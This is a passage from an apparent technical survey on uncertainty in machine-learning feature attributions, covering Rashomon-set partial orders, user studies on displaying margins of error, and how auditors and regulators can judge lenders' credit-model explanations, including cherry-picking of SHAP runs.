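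To see whether the intervals reflect real instability, they retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the range of each attribution. Within each case, they correlated these ranges with the widths of the method's intervals. Across four datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. The method is a quick way to find the least stable attributions in a forest, but a poor substitute for retraining a single tree, because retraining can change the tree's splits. Some of the agreement is probably trivial, since features that the trees barely use will have narrow ranges on both measures.

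An analyst could increase the number of virtual records until the top two features no longer rank above the others, and report the largest number at which they still did.

### Statements that all good models support

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, make paired comparisons across models instead of resamples. They first drop any feature whose attribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. For the rest, they rank feature $j$ at least as high as feature $i$ only if

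$$\max_{h\in\mathcal R_\epsilon}\big(|\phi_i(h)|-|\phi_j(h)|\big)\le 0$$

where $\mathcal R_\epsilon$ is the Rashomon set. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. In a diagram, an arrow between two features means that every good model agrees on their order.

In one toy example, five neural networks have similar accuracy. For one prediction, all five gave features 1 and 2 larger attributions than feature 3. Four ranked feature 2 above feature 1, but the second most accurate network reversed them. Averaging the attributions put feature 2 first, even though the two features have identical roles in the formula that generated the data. The sign of feature 4's attribution also varied across the networks, although that feature has no real effect. The partial order therefore places features 1 and 2 above feature 3, doesn't rank the first two against each other, and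 omits feature 4.

In a study of house prices, Laberge and colleagues counted an additive model as good if its error was at most $200 above the best model's, for houses worth roughly $50,000 to $500,000. For one expensive house, every good model gave the largest attribution to the quality of its materials and finish. Three features, including the size of the garage, came next, but the good models disagreed on their order. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the best model's predicted price but raised the price predicted by some other good models, so the partial order left that feature out.

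Such omissions can hide important features. In the earlier example of three runs, this rule would drop Alice's credit history, whose attribution was large every time but changed sign. A reader can't tell from the diagram whether a missing feature has almost no effect or large effects in opposite directions. The report should list each omitted feature with its range.

Fewer statements also hold when a model can have more error and still count as good. With 16 features, one model supports 16 statements about signs and 120 about order. In a study of random forests that predict income, Laberge and colleagues kept 54% of the possible statements after allowing the error rate to rise by about three percentage points. They considered only forests made from at least 798 trees out of the same 1,000. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, which accounts for some of their agreement, so a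 wider search might have left fewer statements.

If a statement requires unanimity, one model out of 1,000 can block it. Laberge and colleagues defend this strictness, arguing that the model that disagrees is also a good one and that a looser rule can produce inconsistent diagrams. Suppose an arrow needs 90% agreement. If 90% of models rank savings above loan size and 90% rank loan size above age, as few as 80% may rank savings above age. A reader would infer the third ordering from the first two arrows, although it fails the rule. When the sample of models is incomplete, unanimity depends partly on how many models the analyst happened to train, so a 90% rule may still be sensible if the report gives the percentage for every comparison.

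### Choosing a reporting form

| Form | Example | Most useful when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | "Savings added 18 to 24 points" | The size of an effect matters | Readers infer the order from overlap |
| Tiers | "Savings and checking account mattered most" | A group clearly beats the rest | Readers take the order of the names as a ranking |
| Top-k share | "Savings was in the top three in 46 of 50 models" | Runs or models disagree | The share depends on how the analyst produced the models |
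| Side by side | "Compared with all applicants... Compared with approved applicants..." | Two questions are both reasonable | Readers choose the answer they prefer |
| No ranking | "We can't tell which reasons mattered most" | No ordering is reliable | Readers have little to act on |

A top-k share is the share of near-equally good models that rank a feature among their k most important. It is easy to calculate but also easy to misread as the probability that the feature matters in the real world. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) calculate this share in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, which compares models from AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that build models automatically, on 28 datasets. Feature importance varied much more among the H2O models, so a share can depend on the software as well as the data. H2O also produced at most 20 models per run, so adding or removing one model could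 change a share by five percentage points or more.

The same disagreement lets someone choose a model because they prefer its explanation. Woźnica and colleagues give the example of two equally accurate loan models, one attributing a refusal mainly to income and the other to credit history. Reporting the share of all the good models that support each explanation would reveal this kind of selection, but showing explanations from a few hand-picked models would not prevent it.

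Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single SHAP run as one draw from a distribution. Shares of runs can also describe that distribution, although more sampling is better when the lender can do it.

The analyst can choose a form by working through these steps:

1. If the results answer different questions, show them side by side with labels, and follow the remaining steps for each.
2. Decide which uncertainty matters to the reader, and reduce sampling noise as far as is practical.
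3. Choose k before looking at the results, then test the differences between features.
4. If the order of the top k is clear, give a ranked list, with intervals if the sizes matter.
5. If only a group is clearly ahead, report tiers.
6. If no group is clearly ahead but some features reach the top k much more often than others, report shares.
7. Otherwise, decline to rank the features, and report only the signs that are reliable.

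Choosing k in advance stops the analyst from trying different values until one gives a neat group. A lender legally required to give specific reasons may not be able to stop at the last step.

### A model report for the loan case

Suppose a lender explains Alice's refusal by comparing her with all past applicants, whose average predicted risk is 30%. Hers is 94%. After taking enough samples, the lender gets these results, in percentage points:

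| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 21 | 18 to 24 |
| Checking account | 19 | 17 to 21 |
| Loan duration | 8 | 6 to 10 |
| Savings minus checking account | 2 | −1 to 5 |
| Checking account minus loan duration | 11 | 8 to 14 |
| Loan duration minus the next feature | 5 | 3 to 7 |

The first two features form a tier, and loan duration is clearly third. The letter to Alice could read:

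> Our model estimated a 94% risk that you would not repay this loan, compared with an average of 30% for past applicants. Your savings and your checking account explain most of the difference. Together, they added about 40 percentage points, but we can't tell which of them added more. The length of the loan came third and added about 8 points. These figures describe this decision and don't measure how much your estimated risk would fall if you changed one of these things.

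A reviewer needs a separate technical record:

> We applied KernelSHAP to the predicted probability of default, using 800 randomly chosen past applicants as the comparison group. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of these applicants and the sampling of feature subsets. In a test on 500 other cases, they contained the long-run attribution 94% of the time. They do not account for uncertainty from the choice of model. Among 50 retrained models of similar accuracy, savings was one of the top three features in 46, checking account in 44 and loan duration in 21.

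The letter leaves out the 50 retrained models, but if Alice plans to reapply, she should also hear that loan duration may matter less next time.

The letter's final sentence guards against a common mistake. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed participants charts of predicted house prices and asked what would happen to the prediction if a feature increased. Of the participants, 91% said it would rise or fall. SHAP values can't show this, because they only compare a house with the background. The participants may have relied on common sense about houses, and applicants could easily do the same with loans.

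Collaris and colleagues compared three kinds of chart in two experiments with 546 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants understood ordinary bar charts about as well as waterfall plots, which place the bars end to end to show how they add up to the prediction. They had more trouble with force plots, which put all the contributions on one line. In the first experiment, force plots roughly halved the odds of a correct answer to basic questions about which features mattered. The disadvantage was less clear for a redesigned version in the second experiment. Participants who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

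None of these charts showed uncertainty. Bar charts are the easiest to adapt, because every bar starts at zero and can have its own error bar. In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ends, so uncertainty about one contribution also makes the positions of later bars uncertain. Error bars alone would encourage readers to judge the order of features by whether the error bars overlap, so the lender could also leave a gap between tiers and label Alice's first two features "order not settled".

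## Whether users decide better when they see the uncertainty

A loan officer who sees margins of error beside the attributions might make better decisions, or might just take longer and trust the model less. Few experiments have tested this. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) reports the most direct one, in which online participants acted as quality inspectors at a winery.

### Margins of error in a wine-rating task

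A neural network used five chemical measurements to predict each wine's quality on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants had to accept wines that deserved more than 50 and reject the rest. They also gave their own score for each wine, with a margin of error. Two of the measurements, alcohol and "vinegar taint" (volatile acidity), were noisy. Every participant saw how noisy these measurements were and how uncertain they made the predicted score.

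One display showed nothing more, and the other four added LIME attributions, either plain or altered in some way. Wang and colleagues calculated margins for the attributions by simulating noisy readings, recalculating the attribution for each and taking half the width of the 90% range. They printed the margins as plain numbers, for example "−0.1 ± 1.0", because many participants in a pilot couldn't learn to read violin plots, which draw the whole distribution.

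Two of the displays shifted weight away from the noisy features. This method, which the paper calls suppression, adds a penalty to LIME's usual objective:

$$\min_w \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-w^{\top}z]^2+\lambda\sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the noise in feature $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large coefficient on a noisy feature incurs a large penalty, so the surrogate gives more weight to the other features. For one wine, alcohol's attribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3 and vinegar taint's shrank from −1.2 to −0.5, while sulphates' rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Participants could hover over the display to compare the two versions.

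Of the 270 people who attempted the study, 147 passed a screening quiz and 131 remained in the analysis. Each person used two of the five displays, with 15 wines per display, so about 52 people saw each one.

| Display | Correct decisions out of 15 | Trust (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attributions | 12.6 | 1.35 |
| Attributions with margins | 12.0 | No significant change |
| Shifted attributions | 13.9 | 1.92 |
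| Shifted attributions with margins | 13.6 | 1.87 |

Adding margins to plain attributions increased the time people took per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds and did not improve their decisions, trust or confidence. Shifting the weights without showing margins significantly increased the number of correct decisions, by 1.29. It also raised trust and confidence, and took no longer than plain attributions.

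The margins on the attributions added little that could help with the decision, so their lack of benefit is not very surprising. Everyone already knew the margin on the predicted score, and the attribution margins only divide it among the features. If the margin is ±1.5 for alcohol and ±1.2 for vinegar taint, the margin on the total is $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.2^2}$, or ±1.9. An inspector who has seen the ±1.9 has no reason to change which wines to accept or reject after learning how much of it comes from each feature.

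The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Wang and colleagues made many comparisons, so they counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. With about 52 people per display, two averages would have to differ by nearly one correct decision out of 15 to meet that threshold. But people in the sample who saw the uncertainty averaged fewer correct decisions, so a large benefit is unlikely in this task.

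### A system that was always right

Wang and colleagues chose wines whose predicted scores were on the correct side of the threshold of 50 but close to it, by 2 points on average. In 29 of the 30 main cases, the margin on the predicted score extended across 50. Participants therefore saw uncertain predictions and were told that the system could be wrong, but anyone who followed its predictions would have got 15 out of 15.

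No prediction in this experiment deserved distrust, so doubt could only lower people's accuracy. The experiment therefore could not show whether margins help people notice when a prediction does deserve distrust. Any display that made people more willing to follow the system would raise their accuracy, whether or not it improved their understanding. This may explain all of the gain from shifted attributions. Wang and colleagues expect that shifted attributions would also lead people to trust wrong predictions, but they left that question to later work.

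The gain also depends on the measure of success. The outcomes registered before data collection included the distance between the participant's score and the wine's true score, but not the number of correct decisions. On the distance measure, participants did better with any kind of attribution than with none, but neither shifted attributions nor margins differed significantly from plain attributions.

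Shifted attributions also misdescribe the model. The network relies on alcohol just as much as before, and only the explanation has changed. Participants who saw plain attributions gave their own scores margins about 21% wider than the system's original margin, but with shifted attributions their margins were 3% narrower. They became more certain about a prediction that was still just as sensitive to noise.

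In simulations, the shifted explanations were often more faithful to the network than plain ones when inputs were noisy. But the measure of faithfulness compares the surrogate's output for a noisy reading with the network's output for the original reading, so a surrogate scores higher if it ignores noisy features, even though the network doesn't ignore them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and recommend unshifted attributions with margins as the main explanation, with the shifted version as a supplement. They also built a network that itself relies less on noisy features, which avoids the problem, but they did not test it with users.

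Finally, the margins covered only noise in the inputs, so the study didn't test how people would respond if they learned that another SHAP run, or another equally accurate model, would give different reasons for refusing Alice.

### How people used the margins

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 students and graduates as they worked through one or two wines each. Most understood how noise in a measurement led to uncertainty in its attribution, and several found this helpful. One had thought the margin on the predicted score was "a random estimation" until the attributions showed where it came from.

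The interviewees then used the same kind of information in quite different ways. Two cautious interviewees subtracted alcohol's margin from their estimate to allow for the worst case. Another added the margin because the wine might score above 50. A fourth widened the margin on their own score because they considered the attributions uncertain "apart from" the predicted score, which counts the same uncertainty twice.

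The most worrying response came from an interviewee who had learned from a background table that low vinegar taint improves a wine. For a wine with low vinegar taint, the system gave that feature an attribution of −0.1, with a margin of 1.0. The interviewee decided the attribution should be positive and raised the wine's score by the full 1.0. The interval included positive values, but it equally included values well below −0.1, and the chance that the true value lay above its upper end was only about 5%. Afterwards, the interviewee felt more accurate and trusted the system more.

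The background table was a reasonable source, so some adjustment might have been justified. But a wide interval can let readers keep whatever they already believed. A loan officer sure that savings mattered little could read an attribution of "21, give or take 15" as 6. Krishna and colleagues found data scientists choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition, and an interval could make that habit look statistically justified. Stating which comparisons are settled, as the letter to Alice does, makes this harder to do than a row of ± signs does, but Wang and colleagues did not test such statements.

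A display of uncertainty that puts off some readers may also suit others. Among people who saw margins on unshifted attributions, those who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave scores that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the others. This analysis was exploratory and based on three survey questions. In another pilot, people screened for their ability to read graphs trusted the system more when it showed violin plots than when it showed plain attributions.

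### A user study without visible intervals

Slack and colleagues also ran a user study of BayesLIME, but it is not evidence that credible intervals help people. They took 15 images of handwritten digits that a neural network had classified correctly. For each image, they generated explanations with between 3 and about 3,000 perturbations and kept the best one from each method. For LIME, this was the explanation whose surrogate fitted most closely, and for BayesLIME, the one with the highest probability density at an error of zero, a measure based on the error term $s$.

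They then hid the parts of the image that the chosen explanation ranked highest and asked 31 students and researchers with computer science backgrounds to guess the digit. If an explanation finds the parts that matter, hiding them should make the digit harder to recognise. People guessed wrong 30.7% of the time when BayesLIME's parts were hidden and 25.7% when LIME's were.

Participants saw digits with pieces missing, not intervals or attributions. The experiment tests whether BayesLIME's uncertainty measure is a good basis for choosing among explanations, which is useful for an analyst who has to decide which one to keep. It doesn't show how people would respond to an interval printed next to a feature such as "savings".

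The evidence for the narrower claim is also a little uncertain, because the reported statistics are inconsistent. Slack and colleagues give a standard error of 0.003 for both error rates and a p-value of 0.028. With standard errors that small, a gap of 5 percentage points would have a p-value of almost zero, while the reported p-value implies standard errors of about 2 percentage points. The task also measures what people need in order to recognise a digit, which may not be what the network used.

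### An argument against the prediction

A lender could show explanations from two models that disagree, instead of attaching margins to one explanation. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this idea with hotel reviews. Half the reviews came from real guests, and half from paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The main model, a linear classifier, told the two kinds of review apart with 87% accuracy, and the second, a neural network, did so with 79%.

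The researchers analysed answers from 178 people, each of whom judged the same 20 reviews. The two models disagreed on all 20, and the main model was wrong about 8. One group saw only the main model's prediction. Another also saw the words LIME identified as supporting it. A third saw all of this, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The last group saw the main model's evidence for and against its prediction.

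With a single supporting explanation, people agreed with 60.6% of the model's wrong predictions. Adding the dissenting explanation reduced this to 49.1% (p = 0.001). Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.6%, but not significantly. Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduces overreliance (agreement with the model when it is wrong) without reducing overall accuracy.

These averages also reveal how often people followed the model when it was right:

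| Explanation | Followed wrong predictions | Followed right predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | 60.6% | 73% | 59.3% |
| Supporting and dissenting | 49.1% | 62% | 57.6% |

The third column can be calculated from the other two. When people saw only a supporting explanation, they got 11.9 of the 20 reviews right. They correctly rejected the model's answer on about 3.2 of these, so the other 8.7 must have been among the 12 reviews that the model got right.

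Dissent therefore reduced people's agreement with right and wrong predictions by almost the same amount, 11 or 12 percentage points. People became more sceptical, but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. This could still help when wrongly accepting a prediction does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one, but it has no benefit when both errors are equally harmful.

This task left little room for improvement. A separate group of 45 people judged the reviews without a model and got 61% right, about the same as everyone else. The main model was right on only 60% of these reviews, so people would have done about equally well by following it or ignoring it. The result might be different with a model that is much more accurate than its users.

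The experiment also can't separate the effect of the second explanation from that of the second prediction. No group saw the line "Another model predicts that this review is deceptive" without the highlighted words, and that line alone might be enough to make people hesitate. Evidence on both sides from a single model had little effect, since people in that group still followed 59.5% of the wrong predictions. Reliance apparently fell because a second model gave a different answer.

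This limits what the result implies for Alice. Her two lists of reasons came from one model that refused her with high confidence both times. Equally accurate credit models could also all refuse her for different reasons. A loan officer who saw these explanations together would learn that the reasons are uncertain, but would find no reason in them to grant the loan.

### When to show the other side

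Two studies from 2025 and 2026 tested related designs, though neither showed attribution intervals or explanations from several models. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked whether the best time to show an objection depends on how much the user currently trusts the system. Lay participants answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person made an initial choice, saw a recommendation with a confidence level, made a final choice, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. The recommendations came from a simulation, so the researchers controlled how often they were right.

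The doctors' trust strongly affected what they did next. When it was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 8% when it was lower. When it was low, they rejected 68% of the correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then added counter-explanations, in which a language model gave one or two reasons why the recommended answer might be wrong. When people saw these only at moments of high trust (9 or 10), overreliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23% and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. The combined rate of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections also fell. Unlike the dissenting explanations, the counter-explanations apparently helped people tell good advice from bad.

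Showing a counter-explanation every time was less effective. When the system overstated its confidence, high-trust users did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading closely when every recommendation comes with a caveat. A lender that prints the same paragraph about uncertainty in every letter should expect a similar effect.

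Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. On the science questions, making people pause for 10 seconds when their trust was high also reduced errors of reliance, without giving them any new information. The groups were small, with 30 lay participants or 20 doctors per condition. Comparing only moments of high trust could also bias the results, because the counter-explanations could change who reaches that level of trust. Across all the cases where the person and the system first disagreed, the effects were in the same direction in nearly every comparison, but smaller.

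Applying the method to loans would be difficult. The participants rated their trust after every case, and the researchers could not predict those ratings well from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, while a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, got a different result with explanations that compare two options. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with various goals and abilities. Ordinary explanations justified the system's choice, while contrastive ones compared it with the choice a typical person would probably make and explained only the differences. For example, someone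 inclined to recommend pilates for weight loss might learn that running is better because it is a cardio exercise.

Contrastive explanations did not help people reject bad advice. Participants followed 58% of the wrong recommendations whether the explanations were contrastive or ordinary. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 56% with contrastive explanations and 58% with ordinary ones. But people who saw contrastive explanations learned more. On five further cases without any help, they got 47% right and the ordinary group got 39%, after adjusting for earlier scores. People who never had the system's help got 32%.

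The two studies' results may differ because the extra text supports different sides. A counter-explanation gives reasons to doubt the recommendation, whereas a contrastive explanation mentions an alternative mainly to explain why the recommendation is better, so it still supports following the system. In the experiment with contrastive explanations, when the system was wrong, the alternative was also wrong and usually worse, so a participant who compared the two carefully would usually have picked the system's wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the lack of effect on overreliance.

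Side-by-side explanations of Alice's loan refusal could fail in the same way. One compares her with all applicants and the other with approved applicants, but neither shows whether the decision was correct. They might help a loan officer understand how the model works, which is useful, without helping the officer notice that the model is wrong about her.

### Uncertainty about the prediction

There is better evidence for showing how uncertain a prediction is. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 445 people each judged 40 cases. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course. Some had no help, some saw a random forest's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty.

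Seeing the model's prediction made people much more accurate. Seeing its uncertainty as well made them slightly more accurate still, though the p-value of 0.049 was barely under the usual 0.05 threshold. Their confidence also tracked their accuracy better, and they took no longer to decide. But only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone.

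A second experiment, with 600 people, compared a needle on a dial with a set of dots as ways to show the uncertainty. Each showed either one probability or a range. Neither the type of picture nor the use of a range made a detectable difference. For predictions, at least, showing the uncertainty may matter more than how it is drawn.

Marusich and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recording how the predicted probability varied. Before showing it to anyone, they checked it against the true outcomes with the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Scores were low where the forest was right and high where it was wrong. This check is weaker than it seems, because the squared gap is below 0.25 exactly when the probability is on the correct side of 0.5. It doesn't establish that predictions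 made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time, though the same outcomes could be used to test that.

*Why not both?* (2025) combined uncertainty about the prediction with feature attributions. The study had 120 participants according to its abstract, but 112 according to its methods section. Participants guessed whether people earned more than $100,000 a year, first alone and then with help from a model. One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw the prediction's probability. A third group saw both of these and how often the model correctly identified people in each income class. The fourth saw all of this with feature attributions.

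Seeing the model's probability was enough to improve participants' accuracy, mainly in cases where they were unsure and the model was confident. Participants who also saw attributions did better on a test of how the model worked, which asked them to identify important features, predict the model's output and say what would change it. The attributions had no margins of error, and no group saw them without the probability, so the study can't show how adding margins or removing the probability would affect understanding.

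We can't assume that margins on attributions would work as well as margins on predictions. The uncertainty of a prediction directly affects whether to follow it. If a model gives a borrower a 52% chance of default, a loan officer with other evidence has good reason to use that evidence. The uncertainty of an attribution concerns the reasons for the prediction, which may be unclear even when the prediction is not. Alice's top three features changed in every run, but the model's estimate of her risk stayed at 94%. An officer who took the unstable reasons as a sign that the estimate was unreliable would be mistaken, and stable reasons would not make the estimate right.

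People can also learn from experience how reliable a 70% prediction is. Participants in both of Marusich and colleagues' experiments could do this because they saw the right answer after each case. But no later event reveals whether savings contributed 21 percentage points to a prediction. And a prediction usually needs only one margin of error, whereas Alice's explanation has 16 attributions, whose errors may be correlated.

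### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test attribution uncertainty more fairly by asking a question it can help answer. They could build a credit model small enough for exact Shapley values and explain its decisions with short SHAP runs, noisy enough to sometimes put the wrong feature first. Participants would see a plain ranked list, a list with margins of error, or a statement of which features form the top tier. For each refused applicant, they would either name the leading feature as the main reason for the refusal or request a longer run at a cost.

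Because distrust would be justified in only some of these cases, the experiment could distinguish better judgement from general scepticism. Detecting a rise in correct choices from 60% to 65% would take about 1,500 independent answers per group, or 100 people judging 15 cases each, and more if some people are consistently better at the task than others. Testing whether people understand disagreement between equally good models would require different cases, in which every explanation is exact and only the choice of model is uncertain.

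## What auditors can conclude from uncertain explanations

Auditors often have to judge a model knowing that equally good models give different explanations. Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's credit model relies on postcode, which can stand in for race. The auditor could ask whether the deployed model relies on postcode, or whether the lender could have used an equally accurate model that doesn't. These questions need different measurements, and confusing them can lead the auditor to wrongly clear or accuse a lender.

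### The deployed model and its alternatives

To find out whether the deployed model relies on postcode, the auditor measures the permutation importance of postcode in that model. The margin of error comes from the limited number of test records. To find out whether the lender had an alternative, the auditor needs the importance range across equally good models. Suppose two lenders get these results, where 1 means no reliance:

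| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of postcode in the deployed model | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 95% interval for that importance | 1.30 to 1.50 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Importance range across good models | 1.00 to 1.90 | 1.00 to 1.90 |

Shuffling postcode raises the loss of lender A's deployed model by 30% to 50%, so that model relies on postcode even if other models don't. Lender A can't refute this by pointing out that the range starts at 1.00. The low end of the range weakens A's position, because it means A could have avoided postcode with little loss of accuracy. An auditor would also be wrong to accuse lender B because the range reaches 1.90, since B's own model barely uses postcode.

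If the range started at 1.25 instead, lender A could reply that every good model in the class relies on postcode. That might be a reasonable defence, but A's model would still rely on postcode.

An auditor who claims that an alternative model exists should produce it and test it on new records, because for some model classes the computed lower end of the range is only a bound, and there may be no model that reaches it. The alternative might also replace postcode with something equally objectionable, so the auditor should measure the model's reliance on postcode and its likely substitutes as a group.

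Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of importance, which swaps a feature's values only between records that match on all the other features. It measures the information that the feature alone supplies. This can mislead an auditor when the other features nearly determine an applicant's race, because the conditional importance of race will be close to 1 even for a model that uses race directly. Ordinary shuffling detects direct use better, but it tests the model on unrealistic combinations of features.

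### Race and sex in a secret recidivism score

Sometimes an auditor can't run the deployed model. Fisher and colleagues couldn't run COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score, because its formula is secret, but they had public records from Broward County, Florida, that included defendants' scores. They used the records of the 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian to train models that predicted each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. These models imitated COMPAS, so their accuracy was how closely they matched its scores.

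The imitations used five variables: age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony, which Fisher and colleagues called "admissible", and race and sex, which they called "inadmissible". All the imitations were kernel regression models, which base each prediction on how similar a defendant is to those in the training data. The training data covered 500 defendants, and the other 2,873 served as test data. A penalty limited how sharply the predictions could vary. A model counted as good if its squared error exceeded the reference model's by no more than 10% of the cross-validated error.

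| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Importance in the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after retraining without them, relative to before | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Importance range | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

In every good imitation of COMPAS, shuffling race and sex together raised the loss by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three variables raised it by at least 77%. Retraining without race and sex made the predictions slightly better. No model in the class, however inaccurate, can have a reliance on the admissible variables above 3.61, but COMPAS itself might rely on them more.

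To apply these results to COMPAS, an auditor must assume that at least one good imitation of it relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. If so, COMPAS's reliance on race and sex is at most 1.73, based on the bootstrap interval. The paper gives 1.77 as the corresponding lower limit for the admissible variables, but its interval supports only 1.62.

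Nobody can check this assumption without the formula, but Fisher and colleagues tested a similar one in simulations. They generated outcomes from increasingly curved formulas and computed importance ranges for linear models. The 95% intervals contained the true importance often enough when the curvature was moderate, but not when it was strong. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. An ordinary bootstrap of a single model produced intervals a quarter to half as wide and began to fail at lower curvature.

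The analysis gives a conditional answer about COMPAS itself. The lower end of 1.00 means only that a model can imitate COMPAS about as well without race and sex. It does not show whether a court could predict reoffending equally well without them. To look for better alternatives, an auditor would have to repeat the analysis with actual reoffending as the outcome.

This result also does not clear COMPAS of racial bias. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions for minor offences may be a partial proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups. If COMPAS disadvantages Black defendants through their arrest records, this analysis counts that effect as reliance on an admissible variable.

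### How a lender can choose its explanation

Auditors who can't run the model often depend on explanations that the lender supplies. A lender that has to submit only one SHAP run can try several and keep the one it likes best. If each run puts postcode in the top three with probability $p$, the chance of finding at least one list without it in $m$ runs is

$$1-p^m$$

If each SHAP run lists postcode with probability $p=0.8$, an honest lender that runs SHAP once would leave postcode out 20% of the time. A lender that secretly runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one list without postcode.

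Suppose the auditor requires 20 runs and chooses the random seeds. About 16 of the lists should include postcode, and the chance that fewer than half do is below 0.1%. Who picks the seeds matters more than the number of runs, because a lender free to choose them could collect 20 lists that omit postcode from about 100 runs, which would take 17 minutes at ten seconds per run.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this problem for another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. In their example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she needed to earn more and work two more years. The lender hides that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man, even though that explanation changes fewer features,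 which the lender says it prefers.

Such selection is hard to catch even when the auditor has the code, the seeds and the stated rule for choosing explanations. In one test on census data, the provider claimed to prefer explanations that changed the fewest features, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The first 10 cases contained no violations, but eight of the first 100 explanations were worse than the stated rule allowed. At that rate, a random sample of 10 cases would miss the problem 43% of the time, and the auditor would need about 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

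Measures of quality didn't reliably expose the selection either. Hinns and colleagues varied the model and explainer seeds, and compared explanations that could change any feature with explanations that couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average. The researchers recommend fixing the seeds in advance or requiring results that combine several seeds. Auditors who reproduce a declared run can confirm that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, but they can't tell how many other runs the provider discarded.

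SHAP attributions are easier to audit in one respect, because once the model, the background data and the treatment of absent features are fixed, sampled estimates converge to a definite value. An auditor who can query the model can approximate that value with many samples and compare the result with the lender's list.

Requiring specific random seeds doesn't stop a lender from choosing a favourable background dataset or model. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) searched for more accurate models on 23 datasets. In about a third of the datasets, almost all of these models moved the original top feature out of the top three, while in another third none did. If a lender picks and deploys a model because it ranks a feature lower, the explanation is accurate for that model, but it would still be misleading as evidence that the feature doesn't affect credit risk.

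### When a wide range becomes an excuse

A lender that reports the spread could still try to avoid blame by saying that its explanations vary too much for anyone to prove the model used postcode. This objection is serious because Hinns and colleagues found that ordinary variation between runs was often large enough to hide deliberate selection. A lender could even widen its intervals by using few samples, or widen an importance range by counting less accurate models as good.

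The auditor can prevent much of this by setting the rules before seeing any results. The rules should specify the number of samples, the background, the margin for a good model and the largest importance the auditor will tolerate. If that limit is 1.05, the auditor should find that the model relies on postcode only if the whole interval is above 1.05, and clear the model only if the whole interval is below it. An interval from 0.95 to 1.45 supports neither conclusion.

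An auditor with an unsettled result should collect more data rather than count it as a pass, which would reward lenders for producing noisy evidence. Four times as many test records would halve the width of the interval, giving roughly 1.08 to 1.33 if the estimate stayed at 1.20, which is enough for a finding against the lender. When more records aren't available, someone has to decide whether the remaining doubt counts for or against the lender. Statistics can't settle that, and the decision should probably depend on how much harm each kind of error would do.

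### Laws that require specific reasons

Regulation B requires US lenders to give rejected applicants specific principal reasons, so lenders can't simply say that the reasons are uncertain. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

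Alice's two SHAP lists have no feature in common, so at least one of them probably leaves out a principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects the accuracy requirement to the law's purpose of preventing discrimination. If notices didn't have to give the real reasons for a decision, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and name an innocuous reason instead.

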